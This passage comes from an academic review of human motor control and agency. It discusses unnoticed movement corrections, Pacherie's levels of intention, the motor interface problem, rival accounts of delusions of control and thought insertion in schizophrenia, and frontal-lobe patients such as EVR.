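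Part of this gap comes from averaging. The half-degree shift is a mean over many trials, but a person's individual reaches varied by about 2 degrees. The difference between two reaches therefore varies by about 2.9 degrees, which gives the shift a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.17. For the reports, this ratio was 1 at 3.6 degrees and rose roughly linearly with the size of the rotation, which implies a ratio of about 0.28 at 1 degree. By this rough calculation, a person's report after a single reach may be at least as informative about a tiny rotation as her next reach.

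Other results from the same experiment are better evidence of two processes. The people whose hands responded most strongly to small rotations were no better at noticing them, although 16 people are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. A simple comparison of the seen and felt positions fitted the corrections best in every participant, whereas a model that also includes the prior probability of a rotation fitted the reports better. Brain damage can also separate the two abilities. In *Preserved Adjustment but Impaired Awareness in a Sensory-Motor Conflict following Prefrontal Lesions*, Slachevsky, Pillon and colleagues (2001) found that frontal patients still adjusted their movements but were less aware of the conflict.

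### Confidence in a movement

People who report that nothing disturbed their movement may still doubt that answer. Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations*, looked for such doubts in 31 people who steered a cursor with a joystick in a brain scanner. The computer bent the cursor's path on 79% of trials, by about 20 degrees on average. Participants corrected for the deviations whether or not they noticed them, and they detected 67%. They answered yes or no to whether they had noticed a deviation, then rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

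When people missed a deviation, they were less confident if the cursor had strayed further. Pereira and colleagues also calculated how much of the information behind the answers was available to the confidence ratings, where 1 means all of it. The result was 0.96 for "no" answers and 0.99 for "yes" answers. They take this as evidence against the idea that people monitor their movements only to a limited extent.

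But the cursor's error was visible on the screen, so participants could have given sensible ratings from the cursor alone, without knowing anything about their hands. They probably used other information too. At the same rate of false alarms, someone who used only the largest visible error would have detected 42% of the deviations, while participants detected 67%. The other information may have come from the hand, though the experiment doesn't identify its source. If it came from the hand, the movement loop passes some information upward even when the person denies that anything happened.

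Evans and colleagues tested whether confidence follows the slow, unintended changes that the movement system makes in response to error. They showed participants a cursor whose direction did not depend on the hand's movement. It swung gradually from 10 degrees on one side of the target to 10 degrees on the other and back every 20 trials. Participants knew they did not control the cursor's direction and tried to ignore it, but all 20 participants' reaches drifted to the side opposite the cursor. After each reach, they set the width of an arc around the target. They scored points if the arc included the true direction of the reach, and a narrower arc scored more. Participants who sensed the drift should have widened the arc as the drift grew.

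The arcs of 11 of the 20 participants widened and narrowed with the cycle. Even among these 11, the arcs tended to be widest when the false cursor was furthest from the target, about two trials before the hand was furthest from it. Evans and colleagues think a conflict between the cursor and the felt position of the hand lowered confidence. In another session, participants first marked where they thought their hand was and then set an arc around that mark. The cursor was now irrelevant to the arc, but 11 people still varied the arc with the cycle. They earned 208 points on average, compared with 401 for the others.

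These failures may occur even when the person has access to the movement loop's information. In *Feeling lucky?*, people rated the success of a reach without seeing where it had landed. Most relied on what they knew before the reach began, and only about a third also used the felt position of the hand. Yet all the participants could use this information when asked directly where the hand was. A failure to report a signal is therefore weak evidence that it was unavailable, because the person may not have consulted it.

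### Typists and the screen

Experiments on skilled typing provide evidence on both sides. In 2010 the psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump had typists copy words while a computer secretly altered what appeared on the screen, correcting some of their mistakes and adding mistakes to some words they had typed correctly. Logan and Crump then compared the typists' reports with their keystroke timing, since typists normally slow down briefly after an error.

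| What the typist did | What the screen showed | What the typist reported | Slower typing afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed correctly | Correct word | Correct | No |
| Made an error | Error | Error | Yes |
| Made an error | Correct word | Correct | Yes |
| Typed correctly | Error | Error | No |

Typists' reports mostly matched what appeared on the screen, so they took credit for the computer's corrections and blame for its mistakes. But whether they slowed down depended on the keys they had actually pressed. In Science News' *The fingers don't lie*, Logan suggests a hierarchy in which a lower system does the typing and a higher one assigns credit and blame.

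This is better evidence for two loops than a correction that nobody notices. If awareness only required a larger error than correction does, typists might miss some errors that slowed their fingers, but they would not report errors that had no effect on their typing. The experiment also meets the test of separate information, because one process uses keystrokes and the other uses the display. However, the slowing may not show that anything detected the error, because a lapse that caused a wrong keystroke might also have delayed the next one without a comparator. The lapse would not explain the false reports, but it would make them weaker evidence for a second error detector.

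Typists also have trouble stating where the keys are, though their fingers evidently use this information. *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010) asked skilled typists to judge the direction from one letter to another on a standard keyboard. Those who had to imagine the keyboard were slower and less accurate than those who could look at it or type the letters first. Planning to type a word apparently doesn't require knowing where its letters are on the keyboard.

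### Three levels of intention

Philosophers of action had already divided intentions into those that precede an action and those that accompany it. In *The phenomenology of action*, Pacherie (2008) adds a third kind for the details of movement and gives each of the three its own form of control. She renames the future-directed intentions of her earlier account "distal intentions" because the old name suggests that they have no further role once the action begins.

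| Intention | What it specifies | Time scale | How the agent monitors it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distal | A type of action and a plan for it, such as getting a drink of water | Can precede the action by an hour or by years, and lasts until the action ends | Checks each step of the plan, and whether the action still fits her reasons, values and other plans |
| Proximal | This action in this situation, such as reaching for that glass | The pace of conscious perception and thought, within the tempo of the action | Checks progress and side effects in the scene as she perceives it |
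| Motor | The grip, force and path of the hand | Fast enough to adjust a movement already under way | Compares predicted with actual sensory feedback, mostly without awareness |

Once an action is under way, all three levels run at the same time. The distal intention provides a plan, the proximal intention fits the plan to the present scene, and the motor intention specifies the details of the movement. Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants wanted to see a straight line, which is a proximal goal, and they achieved it through motor adjustments they couldn't describe.

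Pacherie extends the command-and-predict loop from the motor level to the other levels. At the distal level, the agent compares statements ("I meant to be there by noon, and I will be late") instead of continuous quantities such as positions and speeds. The extension is reasonable, but most of the detailed evidence for internal models comes from motor control.

The levels are also partly independent, as a semi-hierarchy requires. A routine action can begin with a motor intention alone, and the agent may notice halfway through and take charge. In her 2007 paper, Pacherie describes someone who arrives in the kitchen and can't remember why she went there. She still knows that she meant to go to the kitchen, so she has lost the distal intention but kept the more immediate one. Someone who sits still and plans her retirement has a distal intention without the more immediate one. These everyday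 cases distinguish long-range plans from present action, and the experiments on hands and typing distinguish what people are aware of doing from the fine control of movement.

### From a plan to a grip

If a plan and a movement belong to different levels, something has to connect them. Philosophers call the problem of explaining this connection the interface problem. An intention to eat ice cream consists of concepts and is the same whichever cone the person picks up. A motor command has to set joint angles, forces and muscle activity for a particular cone at a particular distance. Many grasps would satisfy the intention, so it is unclear how the intention could bring about the right one.

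Mylopoulos, in *The Modularity of the Motor System*, examines cases in which a person's intentions fail to control her movements. In one such case, Pisella and colleagues told people to stop reaching if a target jumped, but some hands followed the target anyway. Pacherie takes a similar result as evidence that motor intentions are not entirely under the control of proximal ones. Mylopoulos points out that the unwanted corrections occurred only in movements shorter than 300 ms, so the intention to stop may have come too late.

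She therefore looks for failures that occur when there is plenty of time. People who throw balls at a target through prism goggles, which shift the view sideways, need about 10 to 15 throws before they begin to correct their aim. When they take the goggles off, they miss on the other side for a while. They know where the target is and can take as long as they like over each throw, but they still miss at first.

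In an experiment by Mazzoni and Krakauer, which Mylopoulos also discusses, a person's plan conflicts with her own motor system. They rotated the cursor by 45 degrees, told participants about it, and instructed them to aim at a neighbouring target 45 degrees away so that the cursor would hit the real one. This worked almost perfectly at first. Then the cursor began to drift from the real target toward the neighbouring one. The participants noticed that they were getting worse and were surprised, but they couldn't explain the errors.

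The drift makes sense if the movement loop has its own target. The person planned to put the cursor on the real target, and at first she succeeded. But the movement loop compared the cursor with the place where she had aimed her hand, so even when the cursor hit the real target, the loop registered a 45-degree error and gradually reduced it. This is some of the best evidence that movement control passes the own-target test, because the loop kept correcting toward a result that the person was trying to avoid.

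Mylopoulos concludes that the motor system is "informationally encapsulated" from thought, meaning it has no access to a person's beliefs and intentions while it computes a movement. It can still receive an intention as input, much as a calculator receives a sum without the reason for doing it. On her account, an intention to throw a dart contains a concept that points to a stored pattern for throwing darts. The pattern has gaps for details such as direction and force, which attention and perception fill in, so the intention doesn't have to contain those details or be translated into them. She presents this part of her account as tentative, since nobody has fully worked out how such concepts connect to the motor system.

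Wayne Wu objects that the motor system can't be encapsulated if its computations depend on what the person intends. Mylopoulos replies that depending on an input is different from having access to its source. Joshua Shepherd raises a harder case, an experiment in which learning depended on where people had intended to reach as well as on what they saw. Mylopoulos allows that intentions shape learning, and says they do so by selecting the stored pattern and directing attention. Her reply is consistent, but it makes encapsulation hard to test, since she can count almost any influence of thought on movement as an input. The drift might also come from a motor system that has access to beliefs but gives them very little weight.

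In *Bayes, Predictive Processing, and the Cognitive Architecture of Motor Control*, Burnston argues against theories in which the interface disappears because the mind is a stack of predictive models, each predicting the activity of the one below. If level A predicts B, and B predicts C, then A indirectly predicts C, so a chain of prediction would run from abstract beliefs to muscles. Jakob Hohwy, who supports this general approach, allows for breaks in the chain where a higher level is too coarse to predict the details below it. Burnston replies that every level is coarser than the one below it, so if coarseness could break the chain anywhere, it is unclear why it wouldn't break it everywhere.

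Burnston puts the break where the format changes from concepts to the quantities that describe a movement. According to optimal feedback control theory, the motor system selects commands that keep both effort and inaccuracy low, and Burnston thinks it can do most of this without concepts. In a study by Franklin and Wolpert, a cursor jumped sideways during a reach and then either stayed off course or returned by itself. People corrected only for jumps that would have made them miss. Muscle activity specific to the correction appeared after 90 ms, too soon for a conscious decision.

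The motor system can also generalise. Braun and colleagues trained one group to cope with horizontal shifts of the cursor and another with vertical ones. When the groups swapped tasks, people's movements varied mainly along the direction they had trained on, as though they were searching there for the solution. Burnston concludes that the motor system contains its own goals and abstractions, so thought needs to specify less about a movement than the interface problem implies. A word or an intention can draw attention to a target or activate a pattern the motor system has already learned. For example, a tennis coach can shout "forehand" without specifying the angle of the elbow.

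Michael Rescorla's work suggests an objection. The motor system can minimise inaccuracy only relative to a goal, and he thinks this goal often comes from a higher-level decision. Burnston answers that the motor system can represent goals in its own format. But in the experiments he relies on, people moved the cursor to the target because a researcher had asked them to. The results are therefore weaker evidence about how the motor system acquires a goal than about what it can do with one.

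Burnston also considers someone who reaches for a glass of gin and discovers that it contains petrol. The position of the glass hasn't changed, so it seems only a conceptual judgement could stop the hand. He replies that the motor system may store actions together with their expected sensations, including the taste of petrol. This reply works less well if the glass contains gin but the person remembers that she has promised to drive. The promise doesn't change how the gin tastes. Burnston can still say that a thought about the promise activates a different action, but then the thought has to select the action for a reason that the motor system doesn't represent.

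At this point he and Mylopoulos are fairly close. They disagree about how much the motor system determines on its own and how closely its commands depend on the content of an intention, but both think that plans influence movement by selecting or biasing something already stored, and that the motor system then sets the details using its own information. This fits a semi-hierarchy well, and most of the evidence above supports at least that much separation between planning and movement.

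### What a level for values would add

Pacherie's highest level, which holds plans, also involves a self-model. Pacherie says that people deliberate using a model of their own desires, values, policies and rules of conduct, and that they monitor an action partly to make sure it doesn't violate those values. On this account, the self-model is part of the planning loop and doesn't need its own loop. The woman who sets an earlier deadline because she knows she rarely finishes things is using her self-model to plan.

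Proust's third level would revise those values as well as consult them. Pacherie doesn't argue against such a level, since her subject is physical action. But most of the features that separate movement from planning don't separate planning from values. Typists' finger movements and their reports depend on different information, whereas Pacherie's planner already has access to the self-model. Motor commands and plans also have different formats, but plans and values both consist of concepts. Pacherie argues that distal intentions must be conceptual because they have to be consistent with the agent's beliefs and desires, so there is no obvious interface problem between deciding to be more honest and planning to apologise.

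A conflict of targets could still reveal a separate loop. Suppose a woman has spent years trying to become more honest and then takes a job as an undercover police officer, for reasons she fully accepts. Her plans now require her to lie. If a separate loop were still regulating her honesty, she might find herself drifting back toward the truth in small ways that damage the plan, much as the cursor drifted away from the real target. Habit could produce the same drift, so the evidence for Proust would be better if the drift changed soon after she revised her values, before she had time to practise anything new.

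## Delusions of control and inserted thoughts

Healthy people correct many of their movements without noticing, but still feel that the movements are theirs. Some people with schizophrenia make the movement they meant to make but feel that someone else is controlling it. Proust used these delusions to illustrate her three levels. In her explanation, the level of values turns a faulty experience of acting into a changed sense of self. Most rival explanations do not include such a level.

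### What patients report

Psychiatrists diagnose schizophrenia mainly from hallucinations (false perceptions) and delusions (false beliefs). Kurt Schneider listed the kinds he thought were specific to schizophrenia, which psychiatrists call first-rank symptoms. The neuroscientist Chris Frith (2005) observes in *The neural basis of hallucinations and delusions* that most of these symptoms involve an abnormal perception of the patient's own acts. For example, one patient with a delusion of control said that their own hand and fingers picked up a pen, "but I don't control them".

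In thought insertion, the patient feels that someone else has put a thought in their mind. One patient described a man who flashed his thoughts onto the patient's mind as if it were a screen. The voices patients hear may have a similar origin. Frith retells the case of a woman who whispered that the voice she heard knew all about aviation, then said aloud that she had heard "them" say she had a knowledge of aviation. She had apparently heard her own whisper as someone else's speech.

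The patient with the pen accepts that the hand is theirs and denies only that they control it. Philosophers therefore separate the sense of agency from the sense of ownership, the experience that something is happening in one's own body or mind. Langland-Hassan, in *Fractured Phenomenologies*, asks how a person's own thoughts can seem to be someone else's, and calls this the "puzzle of extraneity". The popular answer is that the patient keeps the sense of ownership but loses the sense of agency. This explanation fits the pen case well but inserted thoughts less well, because patients usually complain that there is a thought in them "which is not mine", as Billon (2011) puts it in *Does consciousness entail subjectivity?*.

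### Four explanations

Frith's best-known explanation of delusions of control, which he gave with Blakemore and Wolpert, is a faulty forward model. An accurate prediction weakens the sensations that a movement causes, which is why people can't tickle themselves. If the prediction fails, the sensations are as vivid as when somebody else lifts the arm, so an active movement feels like a passive one. On this account, the experience is abnormal before the patient reasons about it.

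Frith proposed in 1992 that acting properly on an intention requires metarepresentation. The person has to represent the intention as her own, especially if nothing in her surroundings prompted it. Someone who can't do this may act on an intention without recognizing it as hers. This account overlaps with the comparator account, since *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* (Lukitsch, 2025) traces both the failure of metarepresentation and a faulty comparator to Frith's 1992 theory.

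Marc Jeannerod, partly in work with Pacherie, held that the brain covertly simulates an action both when a person performs it and when she watches someone else perform it. Because the two simulations share so much, a person can represent an action and still have to work out whose it is, and patients with these delusions get that wrong. Many philosophers had thought such a mistake impossible, because someone who thinks "I" can't be wrong about whom she means. Proust takes the delusions as evidence against this view, and mentions a patient who pointed to two other people and said that he was both of them.

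Proust points out that these three accounts explain how a person attributes a single action to herself, and don't explain how she knows herself as the same person over time. "I broke the vase on purpose" needs only the first ability, which she thinks people share with many animals. Her own explanation adds the second:

1. The patient's movement loop is intact, so she feels her arm moving and feels that the experience is hers.
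2. Her control of plans is disturbed in its conscious monitoring, so she doesn't experience the movement as the expected result of her own will.
3. She now has two conflicting impressions, that the movement is hers and that she did not will it.
4. Valuation control resolves the conflict more or less automatically by forming a model of the situation. The feeling of being compelled serves as its feedback, and the patient senses that her self is dissolving or that a parasite has invaded it.

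Proust also describes the reverse case, a patient who believes she controls other people's actions and feels that her self has grown to include them. Proust adds that patients in both cases usually keep their sense of their own history, as she expects if the trouble starts below level 3.

| Account | What fails | What one should find in patients |
|---|---|---|
| Forward model | Prediction of a movement's results | Self-produced sensations as strong as external ones, and slow correction of errors that the patient cannot see |
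| Metarepresentation | Representing an intention as one's own | More trouble with self-initiated actions than with routine responses |
| Shared simulation | Working out whose action the simulation represents | Confusion in both directions, including when the patient only watches |
| Proust's levels | Conscious monitoring of plans | Normal automatic corrections, poor awareness of them, and an intact sense of personal history |

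The accounts differ most clearly on automatic movement control, which should be impaired if the forward model has failed but normal if Proust is right. They also differ on whether patients should claim other people's movements as their own. A patient whose predictions always failed should disown her own actions but would have no special reason to claim someone else's. Confusion over shared simulations should produce both errors.

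### What patients can still predict

Much of the evidence supports some failure of prediction. Frith reports that healthy people rate a touch as weaker when they apply it themselves, while patients with delusions of control rate their own touch as just as intense as another person's. *Evidence for Sensory Prediction Deficits in Schizophrenia* found significantly less of this weakening in a wider group of patients than in healthy people. Patients also make few of the very fast corrections that people normally make before they can see or feel an error. Healthy people take longer to imagine a difficult movement than an easy one, but patients with delusions of control tend to take the same time for both.

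Patients still make some other predictions normally. When they pick up an object, or hold one that is about to be struck, they tighten their grip in advance as healthy people do, which requires a forward model. They tighten it late only when they cause the collision themselves. In *Self-monitoring in patients with schizophrenia*, Knoblich, Stottmeister and Kircher had 27 patients and 23 healthy people draw circles on a writing pad while a computer sometimes changed the relation between the hand and the line on the screen. Patients with hallucinations and delusions were worse at noticing the changes, but they adjusted their hand movements normally. Frith concludes that patients can use the forward model automatically but have trouble when they must attend to their own actions.

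This is close to Proust's claim that the movement loop is intact, though not quite the same. People normally feel a touch less strongly when they apply it themselves. This weakening seems as automatic as a tightened grip, yet patients lose much of it. If the weakening belongs to the movement level, part of that level is damaged.

*Self-monitoring in schizophrenia revisited* concludes that the experience of alien control can't come directly from a deficit in the conscious monitoring of action. In the experiment, 19 patients, ten of them with first-rank symptoms, and 19 matched healthy people had to adjust their hand movements in a sensorimotor task. Nine patients did as well as the healthy group, and these nine were the ones who knew they were correcting their movements. Surprisingly, most of the nine had first-rank symptoms.

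Nine patients drawn at random from this group would include $9 \times 10/19 \approx 4.7$ with first-rank symptoms, and "most" of nine could mean only five. So the result doesn't show that patients with these symptoms monitor their movements better than other patients. Still, at least five of them could monitor their corrections, which the theory suggests they shouldn't be able to do. Some of these five may never have had a delusion of control, because first-rank symptoms also include voices and inserted thoughts.

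Fourneret, de Vignemont and colleagues (2002), in *Perception of self-generated action in schizophrenia*, also tested 19 patients, again ten with first-rank symptoms, and 19 healthy people. They made what participants saw conflict with what they did, and asked after each trial where they had felt their hand to be. This time both groups of patients did not become conscious of their hand movements and then performed worse than the healthy participants. The two results are compatible if roughly half of the patients had the problem and lowered the average. In both experiments, patients with first-rank symptoms did little or no worse than patients without them. This is a difficulty for Frith's account, and equally for Proust's, whose second step places the disturbance in conscious monitoring. Knoblich and colleagues did find a link with symptoms, so the question remains open.

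### Claiming other people's movements

Jeannerod's group in Lyon tested more directly how people recognize actions. In a 1997 experiment by Daprati, Jeannerod, Proust, Pacherie and others, participants made simple gestures with one hand and watched it on video. On some trials the video showed another person's hand instead. When that hand made the same gesture, healthy people mistook it for their own about 30% of the time. Patients without delusions of control did so 57% of the time, and patients with them 80%.

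A later experiment by the group replaced the video with a computer-generated hand. Participants moved a joystick, watched the virtual hand, and said whether its movement, which was sometimes rotated or delayed, exactly matched theirs. Healthy people and patients without delusions of control began to reject most rotated movements at about 15 to 20 degrees. The patients with these delusions, of whom there were only six, reached the same point at 30 to 40 degrees. Healthy people noticed delays from 100 to 150 ms, but both groups of patients needed about 300 ms. Trouble noticing delays therefore seems to go with schizophrenia in general, while poor judgement of direction seems to go with the delusions.

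A noisy prediction could produce these results. Suppose a person's prediction of where the hand will go has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and she rejects a movement if it differs from the prediction by more than some limit. The typical participant in every group wrongly rejected one of 12 undistorted movements, which puts the limit at about $1.7\sigma$. She should then accept half of the movements that are rotated by this same amount, $\theta_{50}$, so

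$$\sigma \approx \frac{\theta_{50}}{1.7}$$

This gives about 10 degrees for healthy people and 20 degrees for patients with delusions of control. On this rough calculation, the patients' forward model could still be working, but with twice the usual error.

In the experiment, however, these patients claimed movements that were not theirs, whereas in their delusions they disown movements that are. They hardly ever disowned an undistorted movement in the experiment. Jeannerod's account has the advantage of allowing for both errors, but it doesn't explain why one appears in the laboratory and the other in daily life. Reliance on vision might explain some of the difference. According to Proust, many studies have found that patients judge the success of their actions from what they see instead of from the efference copy. A patient who does this will accept a hand that looks right. Outside the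 laboratory, the same failure to use the efference copy may leave her without the usual sense of having started the movement.

### Why someone else?

A person who doesn't feel in control of her arm could conclude that she is ill, rather than that someone else is moving it. Frith came to think that failed prediction explains the missing feeling of control but not the belief in an outside controller, because other patients have similar failures without the delusion. Damage to the parietal lobe, toward the back of the brain, can leave people poor at imagining movements and at recognising their own actions on a screen, but they don't say that anyone is controlling them.

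In anarchic hand syndrome, one hand grabs doorknobs or scribbles with a pencil against the patient's wishes. The syndrome can follow damage to the supplementary motor area or the front of the corpus callosum. The patient tries to restrain the hand and typically says that something is wrong with it. Patients with delusions of control, by contrast, intend their actions and do not try to stop them.

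Frith's revised account adds an exaggerated sense that some agent is at work. People perceive a key press and the tone it causes as closer together in time than they are, an effect called "intentional binding". The effect is just as strong when they watch another person press the key, but it disappears when a machine does. Binding therefore seems to indicate that an agent caused the tone, but not who the agent was. Preliminary results suggested that binding is stronger than normal in schizophrenia. A patient with this exaggerated impression of agency who doesn't feel in control would conclude that the agent is someone else.

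If this is right, delusions of control should be more common for actions that have an effect, such as pressing a button to sound a tone, than for actions that don't. Frith knew of no evidence on this. *A pre-reflective indicator of an impaired sense of agency* (Bulot, Thomas and Delevoye, 2007) gives some support to separating agency from prediction. It reports an impairment in patients' sense of agency that was distinct from motor prediction and that the patients could not voluntarily control.

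Anarchic hand is also a problem for Proust's fourth step. If valuation control automatically turned a conflict between "mine" and "not willed" into a changed self, people with an anarchic hand should feel invaded too, because their hand acts against their plans. Proust could reply that valuation control is itself damaged in schizophrenia but not in anarchic hand. Such damage would be better evidence for a separate level than her own explanation, in which level 3 works normally on bad information. But a general weakness in judging strange beliefs would explain this difference equally well. *A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations* (2014) points out that supporters of the comparator have always assumed some further fault of this kind in the patient's beliefs.

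Proust's explanation also gives level 3 very little to control. Level 3 interprets a conflict after it happens, but Proust doesn't say what target it holds or how it detects a departure from that target. Patients keep their sense of personal history, but this doesn't favor her explanation over its rivals, because none of them implies that patients should lose it.

### Comparators, narrators and intentions

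Comparator theories explain the sense of agency from the bottom up, through signals in the control of movement, while top-down theories explain it through the person's ideas about herself. On top-down theories, an action feels like hers if it makes sense given what she believes and wants, and a patient may disown an action that doesn't fit her story about who she is. Bayne and Pacherie combined the two, proposing that comparators produce the immediate feeling of doing something and a narrative self produces judgements about who did what.

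Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen similarly distinguish a feeling of agency from a judgement of agency. The two can conflict, just as two lines in an illusion can look unequal to someone who has measured them and found them equal. A man alone in a room may judge that the voice he hears must be his own inner speech, though it still sounds like another person's. Synofzik and colleagues object that an abnormal feeling alone can't explain the judgement that an outside agent is responsible. In their model, people combine many cues, including comparator signals, context and beliefs, and weight some more than others.

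Maes and van Gool (2008), in *Misattribution of agency in schizophrenia*, looked for support for either approach in historical accounts by people who had examined their own experiences of outside influence. None of the accounts fitted easily with just one. This favours a combination, though a weak one would fit almost anything. Synofzik and colleagues can explain most patterns of error by choosing suitable weights, unless someone measures those weights independently.

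Voss, Chambon and colleagues (*In and out of control*) primed actions with stimuli that participants did not consciously see. The primes changed how quickly people responded and how much agency they reported over the outcome. Some of the feeling of control therefore seems to come from how smoothly a person selects an action, which happens before the movement and before there is any feedback to compare with a prediction.

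Mylopoulos, in *A Cognitive Account of Agentive Awareness*, rejects the comparator as the source of agency. An anarchic hand reaches for objects and grasps them accurately, so its movements must closely match the predictions. If agency consisted in this match, the patient should feel like the author of the movements, but one patient said of the hand's actions, "It just doesn't feel like me". Mylopoulos also describes the reverse problem in a woman paralysed on her left side who, when told to raise her left arm, waited a few seconds and announced that she had done it.

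Together these cases come close to a double dissociation, since one patient had good motor control but no sense of agency and the other had a sense of agency without movement. The second case is weaker evidence against comparator models, because the woman may have predicted a movement and failed to register that no feedback came, as in Blakemore and colleagues' explanation of phantom limbs.

Mylopoulos proposes that people are aware of acting because they intend to act. An intention leads directly to a thought such as "I am raising my arm", and the thought persists unless the senses show that something has gone wrong. As evidence, she cites experiments in which people reported when they became aware of moving. The average reported time was 86 ms before any muscle activity, too early for feedback from the movement.

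Such reports are not entirely reliable. In one experiment, magnetic pulses given 200 ms after a button press made people report becoming aware of the press about 9 ms later than they otherwise did, though still about 41 ms before the movement. A forward model also works before the movement, so early awareness could come from its prediction. Mylopoulos answers that a prediction of how a moving arm will feel doesn't distinguish moving the arm oneself from having someone else move it.

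Her other evidence comes from Ian Waterman, who lost his sense of touch and of his body's position from the neck down. While retelling a cartoon blindfolded, he made 14 gestures in about 20 seconds before remarking that he was starting to use his hands. Glenn Carruthers takes this as a sign that Waterman had no sense of agency over gestures he couldn't see. Mylopoulos replies that habitual gestures need little conscious intention, and that Waterman knew he was acting by the time he made the remark, even though he could neither see nor feel his hands.

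Delusions of control are harder for her to explain. These patients intend their actions and carry them out, so by her account they should be aware of acting. She can say that unusually vivid sensations lead them to abandon the thought that they are acting. But then a failed comparison between prediction and sensation would still explain the delusion, even if the comparator can only remove the sense of agency and doesn't create it.

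None of these proposals requires a level above plans. The narrative self is the best candidate for needing one, because it uses a rich self-model, but Lukitsch describes its predictions and comparisons as part of the rational control of action, which the planning loop carries out.

### Thoughts as a hard case

Proust extended her account to inserted thoughts in *Agency in schizophrenia from a control theory viewpoint* (2006), where she distinguished three comparators. The first, in which motivation and emotion play a large part, underlies the sense that an experience is one's own. The second roughly separates actions and mental activities one produced oneself from those produced by others. The third evaluates the social effects of an action or thought against one's own goals or another person's. A patient with an inserted thought would have a working first comparator and a faulty second one.

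The revision also changes what the mechanisms do. In 2003 the middle level monitored plans, but in 2006 the middle system identifies who produced something, which is closer to Jeannerod's view. The highest system evaluates other people as well as oneself, so it looks less like a loop for revising one's own dispositions. Olson (2016) reports that by 2009 Proust was arguing that comparators apply better to actions than to thoughts, because people don't intend a thought before they think it.

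Lukitsch sets out several versions of this objection from Shaun Gallagher. A person can predict where her arm will go before it moves, but if she consciously predicts that she will think "I'll take the tram", she has already thought it. If every thought needed an earlier intention to think it, that intention would need another, and so on without end. John Campbell suggested that the prediction might be unconscious and keep a train of thought on course. Gallagher replied that people already do this by consciously following what they are thinking, so an unconscious mechanism would be redundant.

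A comparator also seems less useful for thought than for movement. It is useful to distinguish moving one's own arm from having it pushed, but nobody can push a thought into a person's head in the same way. Many ordinary thoughts also come unexpectedly. If a missing prediction were enough to make a thought seem alien, people would experience every stray memory or sudden idea as inserted.

Inner speech is an easier case, because people may produce it with the same motor system they use to speak aloud. On the traditional account, they predict their inner speech and the prediction weakens it, as with touch. If the prediction fails, the speech seems like another person's. *A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations* rejects this and proposes that inner speech comes directly from the prediction, so there is no sound to weaken. If the prediction goes wrong, the inner speech itself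 becomes abnormal and no longer matches what the person meant to say. This account doesn't need sensory feedback, which inner speech lacks, but it covers only thoughts in words.

Lukitsch tries to restore a single account of all thought and action by adopting a theory in which one representation serves as both command and prediction. Predicting a movement in the right way is commanding it, and predicting a thought is beginning to think it. No earlier intention is needed, so the regress never starts. The prediction of a thought is vague at first and becomes more precise as the thought develops, much as a speaker may know roughly what she will say before she has the words.

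On this view, the sense of agency comes from reducing prediction errors over time. Lukitsch compares driving in heavy rain with driving on an empty motorway. The driver in the rain makes more errors and continually corrects them, which gives her a stronger sense of agency. A stray thought also causes an error, but the thinker soon absorbs the error and carries on. Lukitsch adopts Fletcher and Frith's proposal that in schizophrenia the brain gives too much weight to errors it should ignore. It then revises correct predictions, which produces new errors. This could also explain why patients often pay more attention than usual to their bodily sensations and thoughts, which is hard to understand if they merely lack insight into themselves.

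Lukitsch's answer to the regress works if one accepts the underlying theory. His answer about stray thoughts is less secure, because nobody has an independent measure of how long an error in thinking persists. Without one, he can say that the error persisted whenever a thought seemed alien and went away whenever it didn't.

Some experimental evidence supports a link between thought and movement. *Thought consciousness and source monitoring depend on robotically-controlled sensorimotor conflicts* used a robotic device to disturb healthy people's perception of their bodies while they did tasks that required telling their own mental states from another person's. Conflicting stimulation made this distinction less clear. This effect could come from one mechanism, two mechanisms that affect each other, or a general uncertainty about what belongs to oneself.

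Even a persistent error would not make a thought seem to come from a particular man who flashes it onto a screen. Proust's third comparator might help explain this experience, since a patient looking for the source of a thought will probably look for someone with a reason to have it. But the patient would be using her ability to understand other people's goals, which she could do without wanting to change her own.

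## Frontal lobe patients who pass tests and mismanage their lives

If valuation control is a separate level, it should sometimes fail on its own. A person with this failure would move and plan as well as ever, but their long-term values would no longer guide their life. Some people with frontal lobe damage seem to fit this description, since they score well on intelligence tests but can't keep a job or their savings.

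### EVR and the shopping tests

The best-known case is EVR, whom Eslinger and Damasio described in 1985 and whose history Schneider and Koenigs (2017) retell in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*. He was prudent and responsible until 35, when surgeons removed a brain tumour. The operation damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower inner part of the front of the brain. He became too unreliable and disorganised to keep a job, and went bankrupt in an ill-advised business. His marriage ended, a new relationship with a disreputable partner soon failed, and he moved in with his parents. But he scored normally or better on almost every standard test of language, intelligence, attention and executive function (abilities such as planning and switching between tasks).

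The patient EVR seems to have lost his third control level and kept the other two. However, a standard test usually lasts a few minutes, and the examiner sets the goal. EVR never had to decide in these tests what to do next or whether it was worth doing, so his scores are weak evidence of how well he plans in ordinary life.

Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, used two tests that leave more for the patient to decide. In the Six Elements Test, people divide 15 minutes among six simple tasks, switching when they like but following rules about order and timing. In the Multiple Errands Test, they take a list to a shopping street, where they must buy things such as a brown loaf and find out what they need to know to send a postcard, while spending as little as possible.

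Shallice and Burgess gave both tests to three people with head injuries that affected the prefrontal cortex. According to *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* (Chau, Law and colleagues, 2025), all three had verbal and performance IQs above 112, roughly the top fifth of the population. They also did well on tests of perception and language, and two passed various other tests of frontal lobe function. But all three had severe difficulty with both open-ended tests, typically because they spent too long on one task. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and low motivation, and concluded that the patients could form an intention but could not reactivate it later without a prompt from their surroundings.

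Buying a loaf of bread doesn't depend on long-term values, so an intelligent person can have serious trouble organising an afternoon even if any control level for values is intact. EVR may have had the same trouble. Schneider and Koenigs report that a later study linked failure on the Multiple Errands Test specifically to ventromedial damage, which EVR had.

### What each arrangement predicts

The three arrangements of control make different predictions about such patients. The table applies the report's earlier definitions to brain damage.

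| Arrangement | Damage to the level for values | Damage to planning |
|---|---|---|
| Strict hierarchy | The patient carries out goals that others give her but sets few of her own | Her values can no longer influence what she does |
| Semi-hierarchy | She still makes plans and starts projects, but stops checking them against her long-term values | She still tries to change herself, with less success |
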